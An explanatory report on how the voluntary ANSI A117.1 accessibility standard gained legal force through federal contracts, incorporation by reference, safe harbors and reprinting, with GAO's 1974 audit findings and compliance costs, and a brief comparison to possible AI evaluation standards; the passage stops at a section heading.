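# How the ANSI A117.1 accessibility standard became law, and whether AI safety standards could follow the same route

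## What a voluntary standard is and how it becomes law

ANSI A117.1 is the American national standard for accessible buildings. It gives measurements for ramps, doors, toilets and other features so that disabled people can use them. A private standards body issued the first edition in 1961, when no builder had to follow it. Over the next thirty years Congress and federal agencies made much of its content legally binding, at first for the government's own buildings and later for apartment houses, shops, hotels and offices. AI safety standards start from a similar position, since companies are free to ignore them until a law or contract requires them to comply.

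### Who writes standards, and why nobody has to obey them

A voluntary consensus standard is a technical specification that a private committee of interested parties agrees on. It binds nobody until a law or contract requires it. *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* (Bremer, 2013) distinguishes such a standard from one company's in-house rules by its open process, its right of appeal, and its consensus among participants who represent a balance of interests.

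The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) oversees this system in the United States but does not write standards itself. According to ANSI's *American National Standards*, about 240 accredited bodies write them, with thousands of volunteers from companies, government agencies, trade associations, consumer groups and universities. ANSI requires each body to open its drafts to public review, and it audits the bodies and hears appeals. A document that completes this process is designated an "American National Standard".

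ANSI's approval covers the procedure only. Under the rules in StandardsPortal's *Standards System FAQ*, ANSI checks how a committee reached its standard and does not evaluate the standard itself. Someone who sees the ANSI label on a ramp standard can infer that builders and wheelchair users had a chance to argue over the slope. The label is no evidence that ANSI tested the slope. (These are the present rules. In 1961 ANSI was still the American Standards Association.)

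The number after the hyphen in a standard's name is usually the year of the edition. A117.1-1961 and A117.1-1980 are therefore different documents, and the year matters whenever a law refers to one of them.

A committee of volunteers has no power to make law, so an architect can disregard its standard without breaking any rule. Nonprofit and public groups had worked for voluntary compliance with A117.1 since it appeared, yet by 1965 too few new public buildings were free of barriers, according to GAO's *Further Action Needed To Make All Public Buildings Accessible* (1975), a report by Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office.

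Governments have reason to borrow private standards, since a committee of specialists has already done the technical work. ANSI's *Federal Government Activities* describes a 1996 US law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, that requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards. An agency may use something else if this is impractical or inconsistent with other law, but its head must explain why to the White House budget office. By Bremer's account, the federal preference for voluntary standards dates from the 1970s, so federal agencies took up A117.1 before the government had a general policy of using such standards.

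### Four ways to give a standard force

Suppose that a private committee publishes a ramp standard in 2020 whose only requirement is that a ramp rise no more than one inch for every fourteen inches of its length. At publication, the standard binds nobody. It can become binding in four common ways, which differ in whom they bind and how strictly.

A government can put the standard into its contracts. Suppose a city hires a builder for a new library, and the contract requires every ramp to meet the 2020 ramp standard. If the builder pours a steeper ramp than the standard allows, the city can demand a new one or hold back payment. This requirement is a contract clause, a term that a government buyer puts into its contracts. It binds only those who sign the contract and the subcontractors to whom they must pass it on, so a builder working on a private theater across the street can make the ramp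 as steep as before. A city can adopt a contract clause quickly because it needs no new law, but the clause covers only what the city buys.

Incorporation by reference reaches further, making an outside document legally binding by citing it in a law or regulation instead of printing its text. In the example, a state agency issues a regulation under which all ramps in libraries and theaters "shall comply with the 2020 ramp standard". The theater's builder now has to meet the one-in-fourteen limit, even though it isn't printed in the regulation. Federal agencies do this often. Bremer counted more than 9,500 incorporations of standards in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules. Officials guessed that the Code would be six or seven times as long if it printed everything agencies had incorporated, including documents other than standards.

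An incorporated standard has the same legal effect as if the agency had printed it in full. The *IBR Handbook* (2018), the Office of the Federal Register's manual for agencies that write federal rules, states that incorporated material has "the force and effect of law". The director of that office must approve each incorporation, and the people the rule affects must have reasonable access to the document. An agency can incorporate a standard only through a regulation, not through a guidance document. The General Services Administration (GSA), which builds and leases offices for the federal government, used such a regulation in 1969 to make A117.1-1961 mandatory for its buildings.

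A safe harbor, by contrast, is a rule that treats compliance with a named standard as enough to satisfy a legal duty but leaves the standard optional. For example, a legislature might require every library to have an entrance that wheelchair users can reach without help, and add that a ramp built to the 2020 standard is sufficient. A builder whose ramp is no steeper than one in fourteen has met the duty. Another builder may install a lift or design a different ramp, but must be ready to show that wheelchair users can get in without help. Many builders would probably follow the standard anyway to avoid having to show this.

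Congress wrote a safe harbor of this kind in 1988, when it extended fair housing law to disabled people. The law, as it stands in the U.S. Code (2015), requires certain features inside new apartments in buildings of four or more units, including light switches within reach and bathroom walls strong enough for grab bars to be added later. Compliance with the "appropriate requirements" of A117.1 "suffices to satisfy" that duty. The safe harbor covers only these features inside the apartment, and a separate clause covers hallways and other shared areas.

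Finally, an agency can reprint the text as its own rule. In the ramp example, the state agency copies the one-in-fourteen sentence into its regulation and perhaps edits it to allow a steeper slope in old buildings with little room. Builders can then read the whole requirement in the regulation, and the agency decides every word. But the agency has to maintain the text itself, and it may need permission to copy, since private bodies generally hold copyright in their standards. The Department of Justice's *ADA Standards for Accessible Design Title III Regulation 28 CFR Part 36* (1991), for example, reproduces the technical specifications of A117.1-1980 with ANSI's permission and marks departures from the original wording in italics.

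Lawmakers often have one body set minimum requirements and others issue the binding rules. At the federal level, the Access Board, an agency for accessibility, writes minimum guidelines that other agencies' standards must meet. GSA's *National Accessibility Program Standards, Policies and Procedures* explains that guidelines are not enforceable until the agencies with power to set standards formally adopt them. If the Board's guidelines set a maximum slope of one in fourteen, builders would not have to comply until an agency issued its own standard, which could require a gentler slope but not allow a steeper one.

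Making a standard legally binding does not settle who checks compliance. Under self-attestation, a supplier or agency declares its own compliance without outside inspection. The library's builder, for example, signs a form confirming the ramp's slope, and nobody comes to measure it. Even a binding law may provide for little inspection. In the fair housing law, Congress stated that the housing secretary need not review the plans or construction of every covered building. Enforcement then depends largely on whether there is a private right of action, meaning a legal right that lets an affected person sue to enforce a rule without waiting for the government. With that right, a wheelchair user who cannot get up the library's ramp can go to court rather than having to complain to an agency and hope that it acts.

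### How to build a feature, and how many to build

The one-in-fourteen limit is a technical provision, a rule for how a feature must be built. It does not specify whether a library with five entrances needs five ramps or only one, or whether a small library needs any. A scoping provision specifies which buildings or systems, and how many features in each, must meet the technical provisions. Current federal standards put the two kinds of provision in separate chapters. The U.S. Access Board's *Chapter 2 New Construction*, a guide for designers, describes scoping requirements as the part that applies the technical provisions to particular elements and spaces.

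For a long time, A117.1 had technical provisions but almost nothing on scope. In interviews with GAO in the 1970s, disabled people and advocates complained that the standard gave no number of parking spaces to set aside. They wanted specific minimums instead of the phrase "appropriate number". A developer could therefore build one parking space with the correct dimensions and argue that it was enough.

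Federal agencies had to fill this gap themselves. The Federal Register's *Uniform Federal Accessibility Standards* (1984), a common set of rules for federally funded buildings, added provisions on the minimum number of elements and spaces that must comply. The Department of Justice did the same for private businesses in 1991, noting that A117.1 "does not include scoping provisions". The department's parking table requires one accessible space in a lot of up to 25, eight in a lot of 400, and two percent of the total in a lot of 501 to 1,000. Larger lots need at least 20 accessible spaces, plus one for every 100 spaces above 1,000.

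A legislature or agency that borrows only the technical provisions of a private standard still has to decide on the scoping provisions, which determine much of what a rule costs and whom it helps. Federal policy makes a related distinction. Bremer notes that agencies may borrow technical standards, which deal with matters such as a product's size, strength or performance, but should write for themselves the standards that set overall regulatory goals.

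### Which edition counts

When a committee revises a standard, the effect on builders depends on how the law refers to it. Suppose that in 2026 the ramp committee changes its limit from one in fourteen to the gentler one in sixteen. A static reference adopts one dated edition, so a regulation that cites the 2020 ramp standard still allows one in fourteen. A dynamic reference adopts whatever edition is current, so a regulation that cites "the ramp standard as amended" changes its limit to one in sixteen as soon as the committee publishes, even though no public official has voted on the change.

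When federal agencies incorporate a standard into a regulation, they must identify the specific version, and Bremer describes dynamic incorporation as prohibited. Reprinting a standard has much the same effect, since the reprinted text doesn't change until the agency amends it.

The safe harbor that Congress added to the U.S. Code in 1988 cites "ANSI A117.1" without a year. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) supplied years in its regulation, which animallaw.info reproduces. For the shared areas of apartment buildings, HUD accepts five editions of A117.1, dated from 1986 to 2009, or a comparable standard. The regulation combines two of the methods above, because HUD incorporated the five editions by reference and a builder who follows one of them gets a safe harbor.

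### The main dates

GAO and the U.S. Access Board, in its own published history, record most of the events below.

| Date | Event | What it meant for A117.1 |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 1961 | ANSI's predecessor issues A117.1-1961 | Voluntary |
| August 12, 1968 | Congress passes the Architectural Barriers Act, which covers buildings that the federal government owns, leases or helps pay for | Agencies receive power to set accessibility standards |
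| September 2, 1969 | GSA's rule takes effect | The 1961 edition becomes mandatory for GSA's new buildings and alterations |
| September 26, 1973 | Congress creates the Access Board | A federal body now oversees compliance; in 1978 it gains power to write minimum guidelines |
| August 7, 1984 | Four agencies publish the Uniform Federal Accessibility Standards | The federal text follows the format of the 1980 edition and adds scoping provisions |
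| September 13, 1988 | The Fair Housing Amendments Act becomes law | Congress names A117.1 in a safe harbor |
| July 26, 1990 | President George H. W. Bush signs the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) | The Access Board must write guidelines for private and local government buildings |
| July 26, 1991 | The Department of Justice issues the ADA standards | The 1980 edition's technical provisions, with changes, bind private businesses |

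The text of A117.1 entered ADA law through the Access Board's guidelines, which the Department of Justice adopted in its regulations. The ADA itself does not name the standard.

For AI, the equivalent of the ramp standard might be a procedure for evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A committee could agree on how developers should evaluate a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time, before releasing it. The procedure would not bind developers by itself, just as A117.1-1961 did not bind builders. Government buyers could put it into their contracts, regulators could cite or reprint it, and a legislature could make it a safe harbor. It is an open question whether these steps could give AI safety and evaluation standards legal force, and whether developers would then comply. Many builders did not comply with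 the accessibility rules in the early years.

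## How the 1961 accessibility standard was written and what it required

The President's Committee on Employment of the Physically Handicapped, a federal body that wanted to get disabled people into work, requested a national accessibility standard. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower gave Hugo Deffner the Handicapped American of the Year award for promoting accessibility in his community. According to WBDG, an online guide to building design, Deffner could not get into the ceremony building because the entrance had no ramp. The committee put architectural barriers on the agenda of a meeting later that year.

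The committee first worked with the Veterans Administration on a guide to accessible public buildings, which went to state employment agencies in 1958 (Bedigian, *History of the A117.1 Accessibility Standard and What's to Come*, 2023). In *Accessible Buildings for the Disabled* (1981), Adler and Pierman date the two bodies' tentative guide to 1959 and report that the agency in charge of federal buildings responded by requiring easy wheelchair access to the entrance lobby in all new federal buildings.

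In May 1959, the American Standards Association called a conference of interested groups at the request of the President's Committee, and the conference recommended a full standard. The two sponsors were the President's Committee and the National Society for Crippled Children and Adults, later the National Easter Seal Society. The National Society also ran the drafting committee's secretariat. The Easter Seal Research Foundation paid for the research, according to the foreword to the International Code Council's *Accessible and Usable Buildings and Facilities* (2004), a later edition of the standard.

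### The research at the University of Illinois

The grant went to the University of Illinois, where Timothy Nugent ran a program for disabled students. Nugent had started it in the late 1940s as a 24-year-old graduate student, when doctors expected people with spinal cord injuries to live at most three years. The university did not fund the program for its first eight years. Nugent relied on veterans' and state rehabilitation money, grants and ticket sales from wheelchair sports, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Campus's history of support of disabled paved way for ADA* (2015). By 1961 the program had 163 students, 101 of whom used wheelchairs, according to the magazine Toomey J Gazette (1962). Few other places could have given researchers access to so many wheelchair users on one site.

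Nugent's staff built a test ramp outside the rehabilitation center to study slopes. They could raise it up to one story, and they changed its slope and length by moving pegs in drilled posts. About seventy-five students in wheelchairs, with varying degrees of disability, made timed trips up and down it. After each combination of slope and length, the student rated the difficulty, and an examiner separately rated how hard the climb had looked and how it had affected the student. The University of Illinois' *Part Two*, an online exhibit from its archives, describes this procedure. The handrails were also adjustable, according to *No More Architectural Barriers* (Chatelain, 1961).

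The researchers also used one fixed wall and three movable panels to measure how much floor space a wheelchair needs to turn around. They found that a small person in a wheelchair usually needs at least as much room as a large person.

According to the University of Illinois account, the standard took little more than a year to complete, compared with an average of five to seven years, because so much of the research already existed. The project took nearly two and a half years if counted from the May 1959 conference to approval in October 1961, which is still faster than average.

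### The committee and how it agreed

The Nevada Senate's *Minutes of Meeting* (1975) reproduce the whole 1961 booklet, including the committee's membership. About forty organizations were represented. Leon Chatelain, a Washington architect who represented the Easter Seal society, was chairman, and Nugent was secretary. Other members represented paralyzed veterans, blind people, people with cerebral palsy, hotels, general contractors, industrial realtors, insurers, and the makers of elevators and plumbing fixtures. GSA, which later made the standard mandatory for its own buildings, also sent a representative.

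A seven-member steering committee drew from a narrower set of organizations: the Veterans Administration, the federal vocational rehabilitation office, the American Institute of Architects, Nugent's center and the two sponsors. None of its members represented building owners, contractors or manufacturers.

Approval as an American Standard implied a consensus of the groups substantially concerned. The definition that the International Code Council prints requires much more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, and the committee must consider every objection and try to resolve it. The standard was voluntary, so the hotel association could approve it and its members could still build hotels with steps at every entrance. This probably made it easier for the trade groups to agree.

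In the foreword to the 1961 standard, the sponsors recommended it "for adoption and enforcement by administrative authorities", so the text was meant for lawmakers from the start. They also described its specifications as minimum requirements.

### The main requirements

The committee began with the common folding wheelchair, 42 inches long and 25 inches wide, and recorded how much space it needs to turn and how far an adult sitting in it can reach. Most of the building requirements follow from these measurements.

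| Feature | Requirement in A117.1-1961 |
|---|---|
| Ramp | Slope of at most 1 in 12 (8.33 percent), a handrail 32 inches high on at least one side, and a level platform every 30 feet |
| Entrance | At least one primary entrance that people in wheelchairs can use |
| Door | A clear opening of at least 32 inches, and a door that opens with a single effort |
| Turning space | 60 by 60 inches, given as the average that a wheelchair needs |
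| Toilet stall | At least one per accessible toilet room, 36 inches wide and at least 56 inches deep, with a 32-inch door that swings out |
| Switches, fire alarms and other controls | Within reach of a person in a wheelchair, on average 48 inches from the floor |
| Room signs | Raised letters or numbers beside the door, for blind people |
| Warning signals | Sound and light together |

The figures for turning space and controls are less firm than the others. The committee wrote that controls, such as light switches, must be within reach, but it did not set a maximum height. It referred the reader to a list of measurements, which gives 48 inches as the average height that a seated person reaches on a wall. GAO later treated that average as the limit when it inspected buildings, although a switch at 48 inches is too high for people with a below-average reach.

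The ramp rule, by contrast, can be checked by measurement alone. It requires at least twelve inches of length for each inch of rise, so a ramp to a library door 30 inches above the sidewalk must be at least 360 inches, or 30 feet, long. To check the slope, an inspector divides the height of the doorsill by the horizontal distance the ramp covers. If the builder has made the ramp only 25 feet long, the slope is 30 ÷ 300, or 1 in 10, and the ramp fails because the limit is 1 in 12. A city inspector, a wheelchair user and the builder can each do this with a tape measure, and they should all get the same answer.

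Other clauses increase the space a ramp needs. Every ramp needs six feet of straight clearance at the bottom, and if the library's door swings outward, its ramp also needs a level platform five feet square at the top. The library would then need 41 feet in total. A door 60 inches above the sidewalk would need 60 feet of ramp with a level platform halfway along, although the committee gave no length for that platform.

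A tape measure can show whether a ramp meets the required slope of 1 in 12, but not whether people can climb it. The standard relied on the tests in Illinois for that, so a mistake in those tests would carry over into every ramp that followed the rule.

### What the text left open

The committee was far less exact about quantities. It required an "appropriate number" of accessible toilet rooms, drinking fountains, public telephones and towel dispensers, which it defined as the number needed to accommodate disabled people in proportion to how many of them the owner expected to use the building. The definition contains no figure, and it has a circular effect. Where most buildings had steps at the door, an owner had good reason to expect few disabled visitors and could therefore justify a single low fountain. The committee wrote only that "some" mirrors and shelves should be low enough, and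 it did not define "some".

The standard also mixed requirements with recommendations. A ramp "shall not" exceed the maximum slope, but accessible parking spaces "should" be set aside. Local authorities could grant exceptions for practical difficulty or unnecessary hardship, provided that people got equivalent access some other way.

The standard did not cover private residences and had no specifications for bedrooms or kitchens. GAO found ambiguity even in its main statement of coverage, which was buildings and facilities "used by the public". The booklet had only two drawings, one of stair edges and one of the roughened door handles that warn blind people of danger. An architect had to work out the layout of a toilet stall from a list of dimensions.

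North Carolina's building code, as amended in December 1973, closed most of these gaps. On every floor with toilet rooms, it required one men's room and one women's room to have at least one accessible fixture of each type. A four-story office building with toilet rooms on each floor would therefore need eight accessible rooms. Under A117.1-1961, the owner of the same building could have argued that two on the ground floor were appropriate. The North Carolina code also listed exactly which buildings it covered, set requirements for housing, and included measured diagrams. Architects still in doubt could ask for a ruling from the state's Department of Insurance, which enforced the code.

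GAO preferred the North Carolina text because it did not leave these judgments to the architect. GAO did not inspect buildings built under the state code because the code was too new, so its comparison covers only the two documents and cannot show that North Carolina ended up with better buildings.

### How the states took it up

States began to legislate soon after 1961, and by GAO's count 24 had taken some kind of legislative action by 1965 and 34 by 1968. By 1974 all 50 states and the District of Columbia had required the removal of barriers in public buildings through statutes, executive directives or building codes. The 1961 edition was the technical basis for most state standards, according to the Federal Register.

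These counts overstate what the states had achieved. Adler and Pierman point out that most of the 24 early states had no provisions to assure compliance, and GAO judged much of the early legislation too discretionary and too narrow. A state could be counted even if its law covered very little. In January 1975, after GAO's count had reached 50, a Nevada Senate committee was still considering a bill to require accessible toilets in public buildings. One senator explained that the existing law covered access ramps but not toilets. A witness for the bill gave the senators a copy of A117.1-1961.

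Architects were also slow to use the standard. According to *The Past to Present*, Ellars's history of accessible design, a national commission on architectural barriers reported in 1968 that only about a third of the country's architects knew of A117.1. Those who did rarely consulted it, because it lacked clear scoping provisions, explanatory figures and examples. None of the four major building codes mentioned architectural barriers, so local building officials had little reason to raise the subject.

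### What disabled critics objected to, and the 1980 revision

When the standard came up for review in 1971, ANSI reaffirmed it without changing a word. A representative of the Minnesota State Society for Crippled Children and Adults told GAO in 1974 that this was a disappointment. The representative called A117.1 an excellent starting point for a code, but noted that it cited codes that no longer existed, and described its wholesale adoption by government agencies as "a big 'cop out.'"

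Most of the disabled people and advocates whom GAO interviewed were dissatisfied with the standard, and several objected to its specific measurements. Some wanted a maximum ramp slope of 4 percent, less than half of what the committee allowed. At that slope, the library's 30-inch rise would need a ramp of 62½ feet instead of 30. Others said the 36-inch toilet stall was too narrow. A 25-inch-wide wheelchair leaves 11 inches, too little for a toilet beside it, so a user cannot pull up alongside the toilet and slide across. Critics wanted lower toilet seats and urinals, and a space larger than five feet by five feet in front of doors. They also thought the committee had assumed the wrong wheelchair dimensions, and Bedigian notes that many newer models are larger than the one it used.

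GAO did not record how many people made each of these complaints, so they are weak evidence for any particular replacement figure. But there was good reason to doubt the original figures, because university students tested the ramp and the reach measurements came from people who were "functionally trained", according to a footnote in the standard. Someone who is older, weaker or newly injured may not manage the same slope or reach the same switch. Adler and Pierman warned against this approach in general, writing that designers could not make buildings accessible by putting a "young healthy adult male" in a wheelchair and designing for his needs.

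This time the federal government paid for the research. HUD, the federal housing department, joined the standard's secretariat in 1974 and gave Syracuse University a contract to revise and expand A117.1, including specifications for housing. The researchers reviewed existing studies of how disabled people use buildings and tested people with walking and reaching limitations. One result was a report by Steinfeld, Schroeder and Bishop (1979), *Accessible buildings for people with walking and reaching limitations*. Steinfeld and colleagues found many serious deficiencies in the earlier information. According to the University of Illinois exhibit, reviewers for the later ADA guidelines suggested no improvements to the 1961 standard, which is hard to reconcile with this finding or with the complaints to GAO.

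HUD's research became the basis of A117.1-1980. GAO had expected the Syracuse work to be finished by June 1976, but the new edition came out four years later. Until then, any law that relied on A117.1 was using figures from 1961.

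## How federal building and lease rules made the standard mandatory, and what auditors found

Congress first gave A117.1-1961 federal legal force through procurement, by setting conditions for buildings that the government owned, rented or funded. It left other builders alone, so a private theater with no federal money could still have steps at every entrance. Six years later, GAO's auditors inspected 314 federally financed buildings and building plans and found barriers in all of them.

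### The Architectural Barriers Act

Hugh Gallagher, an aide to Senator E. L. Bartlett of Alaska, used a wheelchair and could not enter the National Gallery of Art without help. Bartlett persuaded the gallery to install a ramp in 1965 and in January 1967 introduced a bill to address the same problem in other buildings. According to the Access Board, Gallagher helped write the bill and wanted architects and contractors to check for access routinely. The bill became law on August 12, 1968, as the Architectural Barriers Act.

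The Act, which GAO reprints in full, takes up less than two pages. It covered buildings that the public would use, or where disabled people might work or live, if they also had one of these links to the federal government:

- The government built or altered the building, or had someone do so on its behalf.
- The government leased the building after an owner had constructed or altered it to federal plans and specifications.
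- A federal grant or loan helped to pay for the building, under a program whose own law provided for design or construction standards.

Congress exempted privately owned housing and military buildings meant mainly for able-bodied personnel.

The wording left large gaps. The Act applied when a federal agency commissioned a new building, but not when it rented space in an existing one and moved in without remodeling it to federal plans. Most federal leases were of this second kind. A town hall paid for with revenue-sharing money, which Washington gave to local governments with few conditions, also appeared to be exempt. The Act stopped covering post offices in 1970, when Congress turned the Post Office Department into the Postal Service and left the Act off the list of laws it had to follow. That same year, however, Congress extended the Act to the stations of Washington's Metro subway, then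 under construction.

The Act authorized GSA to set standards for most federal buildings, HUD for housing, and the Defense Department for its own facilities. Each had to consult the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). The Act did not name A117.1. Once an agency had issued a standard, every covered building designed, built or altered afterwards had to comply with it.

That duty was strict, but the Act only "authorized" the agencies to set standards and did not require them to. They could waive a standard for a particular building if this was "clearly necessary", and they could decide what inspections to carry out, if any. The Act also had no provision for a disabled person to complain or sue. GAO later attributed the agencies' poor results at least partly to these permissive terms.

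### How the agencies adopted the 1961 edition

HEW set up a task force, which promoted A117.1-1961 as the common standard. GSA wanted to go further than the 1961 text, but HUD considered it adequate and did not want to impose anything more on its housing programs. The two agencies settled on A117.1-1961, so HUD's less demanding position set the level for both. The Defense Department had already put A117.1 into its construction manual in November 1967. A year later, it told HEW that it would do nothing more, and HEW accepted this.

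The manual called for the latest edition of A117.1 (a dynamic reference), while GSA and HUD cited the 1961 edition. This made no practical difference for more than a decade, because ANSI did not change the text until 1980.

GSA issued its rule in July 1969. Every building designed, constructed or altered after September 2, 1969, had to meet A117.1-1961. GSA exempted parts of a building that neither the public nor disabled people would need to use, alterations that did not involve doors, stairs, toilets or similar features, and alterations where compliance was structurally impossible. It also exempted any building for which an agency had asked for bids, or whose plans were "substantially completed", by September 2.

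Nobody had defined when a building's design was "substantially completed" and therefore exempt from the rule. Architects began designing the Labor Department's new headquarters in Washington in October 1966 and finished in October 1971. A GSA lawyer told GAO that the building was exempt because its design was more than half finished before the rule took effect, but later admitted knowing of no accepted definition of the term. The building had a special elevator for disabled people, but its toilet stall doors were too narrow, and raised thresholds at the toilet room doors hindered wheelchair users. It was one of 30 buildings on a GSA project list that were in design on September 2, 1969. GAO found no evidence that GSA had decided which of them the rule covered.

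HUD's rule, issued in October 1969, had a more basic flaw because it applied A117.1-1961 to public housing "to the extent provided" in the standard, which did not apply to private residences. GAO questioned whether the rule bound anyone. HUD's local offices then applied it to only 10 percent of the units in buildings of one-room and one-bedroom apartments for elderly people, which in effect shut out disabled people with families.

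Only the head of GSA could waive the agency's rule, and by 1975 GSA had granted two waivers. One let a school in Chevak, Alaska, omit an 85-foot ramp that officials thought could be dangerous in bad weather. The other let a community center in Louisiana omit an elevator to a second floor that held a few small rooms and a storage area.

Two waivers in six years is weak evidence that nearly every other building complied, because officials had easier ways around the rule. HEW's regional staff approved exceptions themselves because a formal request took too long. A HUD area office that reviewed 22 of its projects found at least three unauthorized waivers. The Defense Department granted no waivers, and its officials said their rules were so vague and discretionary that nobody needed one.

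### What the auditors found in 1974

From July to December 1974, GAO staff inspected buildings in 66 areas across 35 states and Washington, D.C. GSA, HUD, HEW or the Defense Department had built, altered, leased or funded these buildings since the Act was passed. The staff chose buildings as randomly as they could while balancing regions and agencies, so the results cover a broad sample but are not a precise national estimate. Their checklist followed the 16 categories of A117.1-1961, from site grading to hazards.

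The counts below leave out buildings that lacked the feature and plans that did not show it.

| Problem | Buildings with the problem |
|---|---|
| No main entrance that a wheelchair user could use | 74 of 308 (24%) |
| Ramp steeper than 1 in 12 | 29 of 111 (26%) |
| Doors with a clear opening under 32 inches | 66 of 253 (26%) |
| No accessible toilet for each sex on every floor | 107 of 304 (35%) |
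| Toilet stall door too narrow or not swinging out | 178 of 289 (62%) |
| No parking reserved for disabled people | 181 of 228 (79%) |
| Towel dispenser higher than 40 inches | 235 of 262 (90%) |
| No telephone for people with impaired hearing | 127 of 128 (99%) |

GAO counted minor faults as well as serious ones when it found that no building was free of barriers. It failed a whole category if any one feature in it was wrong, so a single towel dispenser mounted too high could fail the restrooms of an otherwise accessible building. HEW separately inspected 219 buildings, 139 built with federal aid and 80 built directly by the federal government. An official said most of the faults were cheap to fix, such as signs and dispensers at the wrong height.

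The entrance figure is more serious, because wheelchair users who cannot get through the door cannot use anything inside. At the main post office in Fort Worth, Texas, GSA had altered a second-floor women's restroom for disabled people, but the building had revolving doors and no ramp.

Compliance did not improve much as architects had more time to learn the rule. GAO compared 58 buildings whose design was finished before the end of 1971 with 34 whose design began later. Overall noncompliance was about 10 percent lower in the later group. Telephones and water fountains improved substantially, stairs stayed about the same, and parking lots, warning signals and floors got worse. With only 92 buildings, the change in any one category could be due to chance.

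### Why the rule did not reach the buildings

Part of the answer is that GSA was slow to adopt the standard. It put A117.1-1961 into its regulations about 13 months after the Act became law. Its officials blamed internal approvals and coordination with HEW. GSA added the standard to its architects' handbook only about 33 months after enactment, because it was rewriting the whole handbook. From September 1969 to May 1971, architects therefore had a legal duty that was missing from their main instructions.

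For example, a private firm designed a federal building in Rome, Georgia, between October 1969 and April 1971, entirely within that gap. GAO found major barriers there in 11 of the 16 categories. An official of the firm told GAO that GSA had never told the firm to follow A117.1.

The revised handbook did not solve the problem, because other GSA documents contradicted the standard. GSA revised its standard toilet room drawings twice after 1968, but the drawings still did not clearly show enough space for a wheelchair to turn. One architect who worked for GSA always gave its guidance priority over A117.1.

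GSA's staff reviewed the drawings before asking for bids, but they had no checklist, and regional officials said they lacked the time and staff to check every detail. They generally relied on the architect to have followed the rules. Construction inspectors then checked that the contractor had built what the approved plans showed, even if that included steps at the entrance.

HEW did ask architects to certify compliance, with mixed results. In February 1971 it gave a university about $3 million toward a law school, and the architect certified that the design followed A117.1-1961. HEW's reviewers disagreed and asked for several changes, including a ramp to the auditorium. They gave final approval on March 1. When GAO visited the finished building, it found that wheelchair users could not use the ramp because it was too long and high and lacked level resting places.

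The architect of a building for more than 900 workers at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma asked about barrier-free design, and recalled no instruction to do so. Defense officials replied that it would mainly require entrance ramps and minor restroom changes. The Air Force later allowed a ramp steeper than the limit, and neither its reviewers nor the Army's objected.

The government's own reports did not reveal such failures. In 1971 GSA surveyed 30 federal agencies at the request of the President's Committee on Employment of the Handicapped, and every agency reported that its buildings complied. GSA found some errors in the replies. The secretary of the Iowa governor's committee on employing disabled people also had doubts, and the committee inspected buildings with the state's Easter Seal society and its chapter of the American Institute of Architects. In May 1974 they reported that none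 of the 29 federally funded buildings they had inspected in Iowa met A117.1-1961.

Some of this gap may reflect disagreement over which buildings the Act covered, since GSA found that agencies interpreted it in many ways. But the agencies had little basis for their claims. GSA's rule required them to keep a compliance file on each project, and GAO found that neither HEW nor GSA itself had done so. The Defense Department had declined to do a survey for the President's Committee, saying it would have to review plans or inspect every building. One GSA official told GAO that GSA had neither the manpower nor the desire to police other agencies, and another doubted that it had the authority.

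### The Norfolk tax office

Leased buildings were consistently less accessible than those the government owned. GSA had adopted an accessibility policy for leased space in March 1968, five months before the Act. The policy applied if the space was new or under construction, if GSA had to alter it for government use, or if the agency moving in asked for accessible facilities. In those cases, GSA would include parts of A117.1 in its solicitation for offers, the document that invites landlords to bid. Those parts required the landlord to provide access to the building and usable restrooms and water fountains, but did not cover parking, stairs, light switches or warning signals.

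In December 1972, GSA leased about 15,000 square feet in the Circle East Building in Norfolk, Virginia, for the Internal Revenue Service. Over 37,000 people visited the office voluntarily in fiscal year 1974, and another 20 to 30 a day were required to come for tax audits and other business. A curb surrounded the building, and the walk to the entrance had three steps. Wheelchair users could not get in without help, and inside there were no restrooms or water fountains they could use.

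The tax agency had not asked for accessible space, but GSA put the access terms into its solicitation, and they became part of the contract. GSA then accepted the space without making the landlord comply. A regional official indicated that the leasing division did not inspect for accessibility features.

GSA could still have enforced the terms after the tax agency moved in, but in practice it did so only on request. Enforcement therefore depended on the tax agency, which had never asked for access. Disabled taxpayers had the most reason to complain, but they were not parties to the lease. GAO called the barriers at Norfolk typical of those it found in leased space.

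### What access would have cost

Cost does not explain much of the failure. GAO asked government estimators to price compliance with A117.1-1961 for seven federal or federally funded projects, both as if it had been part of the original design and as an alteration to the existing building.

| Building | Project cost | Added cost if planned from the start | Cost of altering it later |
|---|---|---|---|
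| Navy club, Newport | $1,315,956 | $2,880 (0.22%) | $10,800 (0.82%) |
| Navy weapons engineering facility, Philadelphia | $11,696,618 | $65,300 (0.56%) | $282,000 (2.41%) |
| Horizon House, Philadelphia | $712,500 | $5,315 (0.75%) | $11,130 (1.56%) |
| College of podiatric medicine, Philadelphia | $9,010,627 | $10,853 (0.12%) | $39,138 (0.43%) |
| Germantown House, Philadelphia | $4,808,272 | $500 (0.01%) | $3,000 (0.06%) |
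| Compton Towers, Wilmington | $3,577,398 | $500 (0.01%) | $9,000 (0.25%) |
| Federal office building, Dover | $1,826,500 | $2,605 (0.14%) | $16,605 (0.91%) |

Planning for access would have added $87,953, or roughly 0.3 percent, to the cost of all seven projects, which together were worth about $33 million. Altering them later would have cost $371,673, about four times as much. A National League of Cities study put the cost of access in new buildings even lower, at perhaps 0.1 percent.

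Some features cost nothing extra if the architect planned for them. Hanging a restroom mirror lower adds no cost in a new building, but moving one in an existing building cost $36. A 36-inch door costs more than a 30-inch door, but it leaves less wall to build. The larger sums went to special equipment, such as automatic doors and grab bars.

The figures are estimates for selected buildings, not actual spending. They are also for a modest standard. A117.1-1961 had no requirements for kitchens or private bathrooms, which is probably why the two $500 figures, both for HUD projects, are so low. The gentler ramps and wider stalls that disabled critics wanted would have cost more. GSA officials expected landlords of leased buildings to raise the rent if they had to make extensive alterations.

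Even so, these sums are small beside the cost of the buildings, and GAO suggested that a lack of commitment among officials might be part of the explanation. Some officials' comments support this. Navy staff told the auditors that they had regarded facilities for disabled people as luxuries when budgets were tight.

### The Access Board and the amended Act

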